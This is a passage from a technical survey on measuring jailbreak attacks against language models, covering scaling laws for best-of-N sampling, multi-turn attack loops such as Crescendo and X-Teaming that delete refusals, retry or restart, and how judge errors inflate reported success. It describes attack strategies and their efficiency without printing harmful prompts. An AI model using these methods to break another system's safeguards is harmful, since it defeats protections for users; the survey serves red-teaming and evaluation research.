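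After a hundred failures, we also can't tell whether a request is unbreakable or just difficult. A request with θ = 0.1% has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000. Two models of θ can therefore fit the first hundred attempts equally well but give different predictions about whether the success rate will level off.

### Does growth become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider the opposite departure from the Beta model, in which even the hardest request has a θ above some minimum. Their experiments added specially constructed text to harmful requests, using two automated methods for writing it, and then drew repeated replies. Without the added text, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. With it, the share fell much faster on some models, and Halder and colleagues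 fit those curves with an extra exponential factor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

The exponent ν plays the same role as α in the Beta model, C sets the level, and μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have θ arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the minimum θ across requests is θ_min, μ is −ln(1 − θ_min), which is close to θ_min when θ_min is small. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 10 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the curve can look like a power law for the first few dozen attempts and then bend sharply.

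Halder and colleagues attribute the change to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. On logarithmic axes, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, bent well away from a straight line under attack, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed roughly straight.

They also built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible replies fall into clusters and some clusters are unsafe. An attack shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request at least a certain minimum chance of an unsafe reply.

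Biroli offers a simpler explanation for the exponential stretch. Any test uses a finite list of requests, so if every request on it can be broken, the list has a hardest one. The share of requests still unbroken is the average of one exponential curve per request. Once N passes 1/θ for the hardest request, that request accounts for almost all the remaining failures, so the average also falls exponentially. This happens even if harder requests exist outside the list.

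To test the idea, Biroli drew random subsets from a list of 400 harmful requests. Each subset followed the same curve until its hardest request began to dominate the results, and larger subsets departed from the curve later. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, the full list departed from the curve at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge and beyond 10,000 with a stricter one. Biroli's audit found that most of the replies the lenient judge flagged were harmless.

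In both accounts, the smallest θ determines when the exponential stretch begins, but they differ on whether that minimum holds for requests outside the list. If it does, adding more requests of the same kind should leave the break where it is. If the minimum comes from the finite list, the break should keep moving to larger N. Biroli saw it move, but in tests that added random noise to requests. He says that his model does not describe attacks that search step by step for an effective prompt, and both methods that Halder and colleagues used are of that type. The bend on Llama-3.2-3B does not show which account is right, because a stronger attack that raised every θ would also make the hardest request on a fixed list succeed after fewer attempts. Repeating the subset test on attacks with added text would show whether the break moves for them too.

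### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. His model of refusal as a two-part barrier starts from the probability that one reply to one variation of a request is harmful. With his symbols changed to avoid a clash with the Beta model, it is

p = e^(−A − h/T),

with p capped at 1. A is the request's part of the barrier, h is the variation's part, and T is the temperature. With A = 2, h = 1 and T = 1, the reply is harmful about 5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the second term and cuts the figure to about 2%.

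Within each request, the barrier heights h follow an exponential distribution, so low barriers are common and very high ones are rare. Requests differ both in A and in how high their variations' barriers tend to be. Biroli describes these differences with five numbers for each combination of model and attack: the mean and spread of A, the mean and spread of a logarithmic measure of how easily variations lower the barrier, and the correlation between the two. The same numbers can be used to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

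An attack in this model has two budgets, N variations of the request and M completions of each. For one variation, all M completions fail with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging this over the possible variations gives the chance that a randomly chosen variation fails completely, and all N variations fail with that chance raised to the power N. The success rate is therefore

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N }.

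While M is small, success depends mostly on the product of N and M, so 1,000 variations with two completions each do about as well as 2,000 with one. Increasing M helps less once it nears e raised to the mean of A, which is about 6 for Qwen2.5-3B. By then, a variation that has failed repeatedly probably has a high barrier, and more completions don't lower it.

The five numbers reproduced the success rates measured on Qwen2.5-3B for every combination of up to 100 variations and 100 completions, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 requests, 800 numbers in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 percentage points.

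### A drifting exponent

With one completion per variation, θ is the average of p over a request's variations. In Biroli's model, the effective barrier of a request is E = −ln θ, and its values across requests roughly follow a bell curve. The Beta model assumes a different distribution for E, and this difference determines whether the exponent stays constant.

A request usually survives N attempts if its E is above ln N, so each tenfold increase in attempts raises this threshold by about 2.3. In the Beta model, each such increase reduces the number of requests above the threshold by the same proportion, which produces a power law. If E follows a bell curve instead, the proportion removed grows with each step. About 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, 2.3% more than two and 0.13% more than three, so moving the threshold from one to two removes 86% of the remaining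 values, and moving it from two to three removes 94%. The local exponent, meaning the slope of the curve at a given N, therefore keeps increasing. At very large N it approaches (ln N − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of E.

The Beta model's slope rises at first and levels off near α once N is much larger than β, so a rising slope at small N is consistent with it. Biroli's measurements show no levelling off. On Qwen2.5-7B with the stricter judge, the local exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The barrier model gives 0.13, 0.23, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. No single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share anywhere in this range, so the finite list of requests does not explain the increase.

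If the exponent drifts, two models' exponents can be meaningfully compared only over the same range of attempts. A model tested up to 100 attempts and another tested up to 10,000 could have different fitted exponents even if their distributions of θ were identical.

In the model, a wider spread σ can help the attacker at small budgets and hinder them at large ones. Suppose that two systems both have a median θ of 1%, but requests differ a lot in difficulty on the first (σ = 2) and are all about equally hard on the second (σ = 0.5). After 10 attempts per request, the attacker has broken about 23% of the requests on the first system and 11% on the second. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are 89% and 99.8%. Biroli concludes that a wide spread of barriers protects a model better against very large budgets but leaves some requests that break easily. A slow-growing curve can therefore mean that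 a model is uneven, with some very hard requests among many easy ones.

### Extrapolating to 10,000 attempts

Biroli tested the three kinds of curve by fitting them to results from up to 100 variations per request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. He checked the predictions against a separate run on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 new variations of each of the 400 requests and one completion per variation. He made the comparison using the lenient judge's verdicts, then the stricter judge's, and then counting only replies that both flagged. Errors are factors, so an error of 2 means the predicted share was typically double or half the measured one.

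| Curve | Typical error across models and judges |
|---|---|
| Barrier model | 1.05 to 1.2 |
| Beta model | 1.25 to 1.9 |
| Power law | 1.4 to 20 |

The barrier model also predicted results for requests it had not been fitted to. Biroli fitted it to a random half of the list and used it to predict the other half. With successes counted by the stricter judge, or only where both judges agreed, its typical error was 5% to 16%, compared with about 27% to 61% for the Beta model. On a second list of 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 1,950 further variations each, the barrier model again did best with the lenient judge. Under the two stricter ways of counting, so many requests never succeeded that all three curves did about equally well.

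These results are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but they don't show that the barrier model reduces the sampling needed for a forecast. To predict the 10,000-attempt run, Biroli fitted the model to 300 completions of each of 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the run itself. SABER's main test used 100 replies per request and extrapolated only tenfold, a range over which the choice of curve matters less. On Qwen2.5-3B, the Beta and barrier models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, while on Qwen2.5-7B their accuracy diverged within a few hundred.

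The long runs also varied the requests by adding random noise inside the model, which an attacker can do only with access to the model's weights. Biroli repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-3B with the character changes of Hughes and colleagues, and the five numbers again reproduced the measured success rates, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. But that test covered at most 100 variations per request. He did not test paraphrases or other changes of meaning, and the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters.

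## Backtracking, retries and restarts within a conversation

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker's only decision after a refusal is whether to try again. After each reply, a multi-turn attacker can advance to the next step, retry the step with a different message, delete a refused exchange before retrying, restart with an empty history, or stop. Two attackers with the same number of calls to the target model can therefore have very different chances of success, so the same safety training can look much stronger against one than the other.

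### Two control loops

Russinovich and colleagues automated Crescendo with a program that keeps two histories of each conversation, one for the target model and one for the attacking model (GPT-4 in their tests). The attacking model's history contains every question asked so far, summaries of the replies and a judge's scores. In each round, the attacking model uses this history to write the next question. If another judge detects a refusal or a triggered content filter, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused, so that the attacking model can avoid repeating it.

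Each run lasted up to ten rounds. In the published pseudocode, a refused question counts as a round, so a run makes at most ten calls to the target model. Every run starts with both histories empty, and the attacking model carries nothing over from earlier runs.

Restarting greatly increased the chance of success. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4, single runs succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, but at least one of ten runs succeeded on 98% of the requests. Restarts also reversed the ranking of two rival attacks. PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, had a higher average success rate per run than many-shot jailbreaking (40% compared with 37%), but over ten runs it succeeded on fewer requests (76% compared with 86%).

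In X-Teaming, an attack by Rahman and colleagues, a planning model writes 50 plans for each request, in five batches, and sees the earlier batches so that it can avoid repeating them. The program picks ten plans at random and holds a separate conversation for each. A judge scores every reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 5 ends the conversation as a success. The attack moves to the next step if the score is at least as high as the previous step's. Otherwise, another model rewrites the message using the judge's explanation, and the program retries the step up to four times. Only the best-scoring exchange from each step goes into the history used for later steps.

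X-Teaming therefore reacts to a falling score, while Crescendo reacts to a refusal. X-Teaming's first step has no earlier score to compare with, so in the published pseudocode a refusal at that step stays in the history and the attack continues.

Retries count towards X-Teaming's limit of seven turns per conversation, so the standard configuration can make at most 70 calls per request. If retries were counted separately, the maximum would be 350. For the larger configuration, the maximum is 500 rather than 3,000.

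### A five-turn example

Suppose that an attack needs five turns to succeed in order, that each message has a probability p of getting a usable reply, and that all tries are independent. Without retries, a conversation ends at the first refusal, so it succeeds with probability p^5. An attacker who can hold up to R conversations succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p^5)^R.

An attacker who instead stays in one conversation, deletes each refusal and retries a turn up to r times succeeds with probability

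[1 − (1 − p)^(r+1)]^5.

The table compares these attackers before and after training that halves p from 0.6 to 0.3. The averages count calls to the target model and assume that the attacker stops after the first complete success.

| Attack | Success, p = 0.6 | Average calls | Success, p = 0.3 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, no retries | 8% | 2.3 | 0.24% | 1.4 |
| Up to ten conversations, no retries | 55% | 16.5 | 2.4% | 14.1 |
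| One conversation, up to three retries per turn | 88% | 7.7 | 25% | 7.9 |

Retrying a turn is much more efficient than restarting here, because a restart discards every turn that has already succeeded. With p = 0.6, the attacker who retries uses fewer than half as many calls as the one who restarts, and succeeds more often.

The measured benefit of training also depends on the attack. Halving p cuts the success rate of a single conversation 32-fold, but it cuts the success rate with three retries per turn only about 3.5-fold. An attacker who can only restart needs about 333 conversations instead of ten to get back to 55%. An attacker who can retry needs nine retries per turn instead of three to get back to 87%, which raises the average number of calls from about 8 to about 15. An attacker who combines up to ten conversations with three retries per turn succeeds 95% of the time even after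 training, using an average of 29 calls.

A developer who tested only single conversations would see a 32-fold improvement, but an attacker who can delete refusals could undo nearly all of it by making twice as many calls.

### Where independence fails

Each turn in a real conversation changes the context for the next, so turns are not independent. Russinovich and colleagues measured this on Llama 2-70B with a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The attack had three requests, and they estimated compliance from the probabilities of the words that typically began the model's agreements and refusals. The second request had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and 99.99% after the first. The third had a 17.3% chance after the second alone and 99.9% after both. When they reworded the third request to name the type of word directly, its chance of success fell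 below 1%, even after both earlier turns.

This is one task on an old model, but it shows how retries and restarts can fix different problems. A retry helps if the last message was unlucky or badly worded, but much less if the problem lies in earlier turns. Suppose, in the five-turn example with p = 0.6, that half of all openings lead to a context in which the last turn can never succeed. With three retries per turn, one conversation succeeds 44% of the time, and even unlimited retries can't raise that above 50%. Adding a second conversation with a new opening, also with three retries per turn, raises the chance of at least one success to 69%.

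Requests also differ in difficulty. A turn that has failed three times is more likely to be a hard one, so the fourth try has a lower chance of success than the first try had on average. However, an attacking model that reads a refusal may write a better message next time, which would raise the chance of success. The formulas above leave out both effects.

### Refusals left in the history

Deleting a refusal before retrying is worthwhile only if the refusal would have made the next reply worse for the attacker. One reason to expect this is that a language model tends to continue the pattern of the preceding text, including any refusal. *GRAF* (2025) presents an attack based on this idea, which rewrites the target's earlier replies to remove their safety warnings. The paper supports the idea with examples of warnings followed by refusals.

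The simplest evidence is a correlation between early refusals and lower attack success. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites multilingual attack tests by Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which the success rate was 54.7% overall but 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. *ADVERSA* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small sample. Of four successful attacks in 15 conversations, three worked on the first message and one followed a first-round refusal. But models are more likely to refuse the hardest requests immediately, and those requests would probably fail later even if the refusal itself had no effect.

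Recovery from refusals also varies by model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to hold conversations and tracked refusals in the first two of five turns. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. They also took failed conversations, removed one earlier exchange at a time and drew a new final reply. Only 5.9% of the new replies were harmful, so most individual exchanges had not caused the failure, although this test covered all earlier exchanges, not just refusals.

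Jordan's own experiment varies what comes before the request. It uses door-in-the-face, a social psychology technique in which a person makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. Jordan wrote 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a class of institutions, and put them to nine models. In one condition, the question came first. In another, it followed a harmless factual question that the model had answered. In a third, it followed an exaggerated version of the same question, designed to get a refusal. The table gives the share of questions that each of five models answered.

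| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless exchange | After the exaggerated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

If the refusal comes on the first turn, deleting it returns the attacker to the condition in the first column. In this experiment, that would help the attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5 but not against Opus 5, where it would lower compliance. The refusal may not be the cause of the lower figures, though, because a harmless exchange reduced compliance on all nine models, and by more than the exaggerated request did.

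Attackers usually want content they can use rather than the opinions these questions ask for. Jordan also tested six of the models on borderline benchmark requests that they sometimes refused, many of which were for instructions, code or text to send. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. When the request is for usable content, a refusal in the history therefore seems to have no effect or to help the defender, and how much an attacker gains by deleting it depends on the model.

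### What a larger budget adds

*MT-JailBench* compared a budget of 10 calls and no restarts with a budget of 50 calls for five multi-turn attacks, all limited to five turns per conversation. With 50 calls, Zhang and colleagues kept roughly each attack's original settings, so the larger budget added something different to each attack. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with the small budget first.

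| Attack | Main addition in the large budget | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Ten retries per turn instead of three | 79.3% → 74.2% | 24.8% → 24.1% | 57.9% → 61.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Three prepared message sequences instead of one | 79.3% → 86.8% | 65.4% → 71.1% | 88.7% → 93.1% |
| Chain of Attack | Three prepared sequences instead of one, and more rewrites | 80.5% → 92.5% | 45.9% → 81.1% | 62.9% → 83.7% |
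| ActorBreaker | Restarts with up to five plans instead of one | 30.8% → 64.8% | 15.1% → 35.2% | 25.2% → 52.2% |
| X-Teaming | Restarts with up to ten plans instead of one | 71.7% → 87.9% | 31.8% → 56.6% | 45.3% → 76.6% |

The two attacks that gained restarts improved by 16 to 34 points on these models. Chain of Attack, which prepares messages that move steadily closer in meaning to the harmful request, gained the most on GPT-5. It can return to earlier turns repeatedly until it runs out of calls. Its own judge is lenient, which inflates both of its figures.

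Crescendo barely changed under the large budget, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparatively stable. But that budget included more retries and no listed restarts, so the result shows only that extra retries did little. Russinovich and colleagues' ten runs against GPT-4 show that Crescendo can gain a lot from restarting.

In the five-turn example with p = 0.3, increasing the retries from three to ten per turn should raise the success rate from 25% to 90%, but on GPT-5 it stayed at about 24%. One likely reason is that this version of Crescendo retries only when the judge gives a reply the lowest score, which marks a refusal. If the target model answers all five messages harmlessly, the conversation fails without a retry. Another likely reason is that some requests or routes may be almost impossible to break, however often the attacker rewords a message.

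Restarts also helped less than they would have if conversations were independent. Fifty calls allow five conversations of ten calls each. If X-Teaming had an independent 31.8% chance per conversation on every GPT-5 request, five conversations would break 85% of the requests. The measured rate was 56.6%, which suggests that the remaining requests were harder than average.

### Control rules and plans

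Zhang and colleagues next tested which parts of an attack matter most. They ran Crescendo against GPT-4o, replacing one part at a time with the equivalent from another attack and allowing 20 calls and three retries per turn. Replacing the part that writes new messages substantially lowered the success rate. Changing how the attack rewrites failed messages, or the rules for when to advance and retry, had a smaller effect. To make the parts interchangeable, they replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with retries, so the experiment does not measure the value of returning to an earlier turn.

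GPT-4o may also have been a poor target for measuring the control rules, because Crescendo already succeeded on nearly 80% of requests. Zhang and colleagues later combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewriting method and control rules, and tested the combination on 21 models without restarts. Compared with Crescendo, it raised the success rate only from 78.6% to 84.3% on GPT-4o, but from 25.2% to 38.7% on GPT-5 and from 28.3% to 65.4% on Qwen 3.5 Flash. The combination beat both original attacks on every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Sonnet, Crescendo alone succeeded on 30.8% of requests and the combination on 24.5%. Because the rewriting method and the control rules changed together, the gains can't be credited to either one.

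Zhang and colleagues also tested whether restarts need different plans. They gave the message writers from X-Teaming and Crescendo the same rewriting method and control rules, and ran each up to 15 times per request, dropping requests once they broke. X-Teaming's writer followed a new plan in every run, while Crescendo's kept the same general strategy and used a high temperature to vary its messages. Crescendo's success rate rose quickly over the first few runs and X-Teaming's rose more gradually, but they ended at similar levels, with some requests still unbroken.

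The plans may have added so little because they led to similar conversations. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the messages from different runs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Against Llama-3-70B, X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.756 compared with 0.784, but averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Perhaps the conversations were similar because all the plans had to end at the same harmful request.

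### Are extra turns just extra tries?

A six-turn conversation uses six calls to the target model. If it succeeds more often than a single prompt, the context may have helped, or the attacker may have benefited from more calls. A fair comparison would give the single-turn attacker six prompts.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attack scripts, each with two to six prewritten messages, with single prompts for the same harmful requests. The scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. Among the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. But the comparison did not match the number of calls, since each single prompt used one and each six-turn script used six. The collection also kept only scripts that had already worked well against several models,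 which favours the scripts.

Repeating a script also helps the attacker. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 68.2% of the scripts succeeded on the first try, 91.3% within five tries and 93.8% within ten, according to one of the two judges. These are percentages of scripts, not of harmful requests, so they aren't directly comparable with ASR@N figures elsewhere.

Results from separate studies give no sign that multi-turn attacks always succeed more often than a well-written single prompt for a given number of calls. On GPT-4o, the multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded on 79% of 159 HarmBench requests within ten calls, while single-turn best-of-N sampling in Hughes and colleagues' tests took 100 calls to reach 50%. On GPT-5, a stronger single-turn attack, the combined attack in *Fair ASR*, which rewords and disguises one prompt, succeeded on 85% of requests within 20 calls, compared with 57% within 50 calls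 for the multi-turn attack X-Teaming. The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because the judges differ, as do the requests in the GPT-5 comparison.

Another approach is to combine the attacker's messages from a conversation into one prompt, leaving out the model's replies. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with 537 conversations in which human attackers had succeeded. They formatted each set of messages in three ways: as a bulleted list, a numbered list and a list inside a short program. They report that the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 71.5% to 89.0%. The higher figure counts the best of the three formats for each conversation, so the comparison is between three final replies and one.

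Individual formats did about as well as the conversations. Across four models and three formats, the change ranged from -7.8 to +14.3 points and averaged about +2. The converted prompts also used fewer calls, since a conversation needs one call per turn. However, they produced fewer replies with the maximum harm score in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, 31.7% of the conversations reached that score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the converted prompts. The turns may therefore have made answers more complete but not much more likely.

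The call counts also leave out the work of the human attackers, who had already found the successful messages that the conversions reused, possibly after many failures. Ha and colleagues' results show that a successful conversation can often fit into one prompt, but not that a single-turn attacker could have found that prompt with the same number of calls.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of context from the effect of repeated tries more directly. They studied five successful Crescendo conversations on two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them with extra training against single-turn jailbreaks. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many earlier turns they included in the model's context. As they added turns, a classifier trained on the model's internal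 activations labelled less of the reply as harmful, usually with a sharp drop after the first addition. The number of tries was the same throughout, so the context must have caused the change.

They then pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. On these models, the content of the earlier turns mattered much more than whether it was split into turns. The conversation was still useful to the attacker because it got the target model to write the replies that made up most of that content.

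Not every turn in a successful conversation contributes to the harmful reply. He and colleagues removed one earlier exchange at a time from such conversations and drew a new final reply, which was still harmful 52.9% of the time. The other 47.1% probably overstates how many exchanges were necessary, since a new draw can produce a refusal even when the history is unchanged.

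## How judges and estimators distort success at large budgets

After an attack runs, a judge decides which replies count as successes, and an estimator turns those verdicts into a curve of success rate against number of attempts. Errors in either step that hardly matter at one attempt can account for most of the reported success at a thousand.

### How false positives build up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its harmless ones. With one attempt per request, the reported success rate is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, so the reported rate rises to 63%. The table gives the reported success rate against this model for three false positive rates.

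| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Missed successes do less damage. As Nguyen and colleagues write it, the probability that a judge flags an attempt is

(true positive rate) × θ + (false positive rate) × (1 − θ).

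A judge that catches half of the real successes and makes no false flags halves the measured θ of every request. The attacker then seems to need about twice as many attempts, which shifts the success curve but barely changes its shape. False positives instead set a minimum for the measured θ. If that minimum is 0.1%, almost every request looks broken after a few thousand attempts, and the share that looks unbroken falls exponentially instead of following a power law.

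The floor can also hide the effect of safety training. If training cuts θ on a request from 1% to 0.01%, the success rate measured by a judge with a 0.1% false positive rate falls from about 1.1% to 0.11%, so a hundredfold improvement looks tenfold. The improvement is understated most on the hardest requests, which determine the exponent.

### Judges checked against people

Biroli checked the two judges from his 10,000-attempt run on Qwen2.5-3B. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier from IBM, was the lenient one, and HarmBench's own classifier was stricter. He graded 500 of the run's 4 million replies by hand in a blind audit, leaving out 37 he was unsure about. After weighting the results to match the full set, he estimated that 14% of the replies Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged and 88% of those both flagged.

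Even the stricter judge makes too many errors for a budget this large. The audit implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.06% of the replies. If those errors were spread evenly across requests, a model that never failed would appear to fail on about 45% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each.

A judge's error rate varies by request. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 audited replies that only Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, and its false flags made up about 1.4% of all replies to those requests. At large budgets, its success curve therefore mostly measures the judge's mistakes. When Biroli added a single false positive rate to his model, the best fit was about 0.3%, well below the 1.4% on the hardest requests.

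The audit also found three harmful replies among 96 that neither judge had flagged. About 95% of all replies fell into this unflagged group, so the same rate across the whole group would mean roughly 120,000 missed successes, four times as many as the judges caught. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a low success rate from a strict judge does not prove that a model is safe.

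Other judges make different errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of human graders on 596 replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. For three general chat models used as judges, 81% to 94% of flags were correct, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies.

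Gao recommends correcting the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This correction is rough at large N because a single precision figure corrects easy requests too much and hard ones too little. An easy request may have hundreds of real successes, so a few false flags don't change whether it counts as broken, while a hard request may count as broken because of one false flag.

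Validation sets of a few hundred replies are also too small for testing a judge at large budgets. A judge that makes no errors on 596 harmless replies could still have a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would produce a measured success rate of 99% after 1,000 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful reply. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence, the judge would have to label about 30,000 harmless replies without an error.

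*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, using 6,642 human labels on replies to five attacks. The four judges it tested were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and best-of-N sampling benefited disproportionately from their false positives. However, the set contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies only to difficult replies.

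### Different judges, different rankings

Nguyen and colleagues found a 50% success rate when they repeated unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, but this figure depended heavily on the judge, a language model with a strict scoring guide. On the same test, the rate was 80% under a trained classifier and 100% under a check for missing refusal phrases. The refusal check counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, even if it is incoherent. An informal review by hand put the rate at about 42%.

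The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Attacks that translate the request into a less widely used language, such as Zulu, succeeded 96% of the time under the refusal check but 2.7% under the stricter language-model grader, falling from first to last among eight attacks. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The trained classifier was stricter than the language-model grader on an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, which had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37% under the grader.

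Multi-turn attacks show similar differences. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang et al.) compares the success rate according to each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree, both at the larger budget of up to 50 calls.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge → all three | GPT-5, own judge → all three |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 64.8% | 24.1% → 19.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 49.1% | 81.1% → 20.8% |
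| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 43.4% | 35.2% → 25.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 17.6% | 71.1% → 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 72.6% | 56.6% → 37.7% |

Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates through a series of small requests, fell from third place to last on GPT-4o. The lower figure may understate what the attack could achieve with a better judge. An attack that stops when its own judge reports success can end a conversation that would have succeeded a turn or two later. Requiring all three judges to agree also discards any real success that one of them misses.

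Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues scored 310,000 replies with two judges, which agreed on 87.6% of them. One was a safety classifier that also flagged replies for repeating the request's harmful intent, even if they contained no harmful content. The team's main judge also counted some mild replies as successes. Under the SAGE defence, writing requests as code succeeded for 22 of 100 requests on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. These figures fell to 8 and 1 when only replies with operationally useful details were counted.

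Calling the judge several times on the same reply can remove some errors. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if every call returns a harmful verdict. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless reply on each call, the chance that three calls all flag it is one in a million. Repetition doesn't help when the judge makes the same error on every call, and it also discards real successes that the judge flags on only some calls.

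Hughes and colleagues automatically filtered the replies that GPT-4o, the judge, had flagged as successes, then read the rest by hand. The filters excluded replies of 50 words or fewer, replies that differed from the request by no more than eight words, and replies with phrases typical of a model trying to decode the scrambled text. Reading the rest was manageable because the attack stopped at its first flagged success, leaving at most about one reply per request. The review removed false positives but could not find successes that GPT-4o had missed. It also could not recover the attempts a run lost when a false positive stopped it early.

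### Turning recorded attempts into a curve

Suppose a tester makes M attempts at a request and k of them succeed. To estimate the success rate for N attempts, imagine choosing N of the M at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance that the chosen set contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N).

The average of this quantity across requests estimates ASR@N. For a request with one success in 100 attempts, the quantity is 1% at N = 1, 50% at N = 50 and 100% at N = 100.

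The formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the test. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves this by counting sets of attempts. All N independent attempts in a given set fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so the expected share of such sets in which every attempt fails is also (1 − θ)^N.

The formula needs at least as many recorded attempts, M, as the budget, N. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists when M is smaller than N, because the expected value of any estimate from M attempts is a polynomial in θ of degree at most M, while the true success rate has degree N. Estimating success at budgets larger than M therefore requires an assumption about the distribution of θ, such as the Beta model.

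Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a simple estimator that substitutes the observed success rate k/M for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N. This estimator is too low on average whenever N is above 1. The success curve flattens as θ rises, so underestimating θ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. For a request with θ = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, the true ASR@100 is 63%, but the simple estimator averages 47%.

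The problem is worst for requests with no success yet, because the estimator puts their success rate at zero for any budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ = 0.1%, the estimator's average prediction for 1,000 attempts, using data from 100, is about 10%, but the true rate is 63%.

A low standard error doesn't rule out this bias. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about a related measure, the chance that all of several attempts succeed. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies around its own average, and that average may be wrong.

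### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping imitates repeating an experiment by drawing at random from its recorded data many times. Hughes and colleagues used a form of bootstrapping when they reshuffled their recorded attempts, and their reshuffling approximates the subset formula if every request has a fixed number of attempts.

But their attack stopped at the first success, so the record for each broken request had only one success, at the end. Shuffling moves that success to a random position, which makes early success look too likely. For a request with θ = 1%, shuffling gives an average success rate of 4.7% at one attempt and 85% at 100, instead of 1% and 63%. The bias disappears at the maximum number of attempts, so the published curves are probably too high in their early parts and make success appear to grow more slowly than it did.

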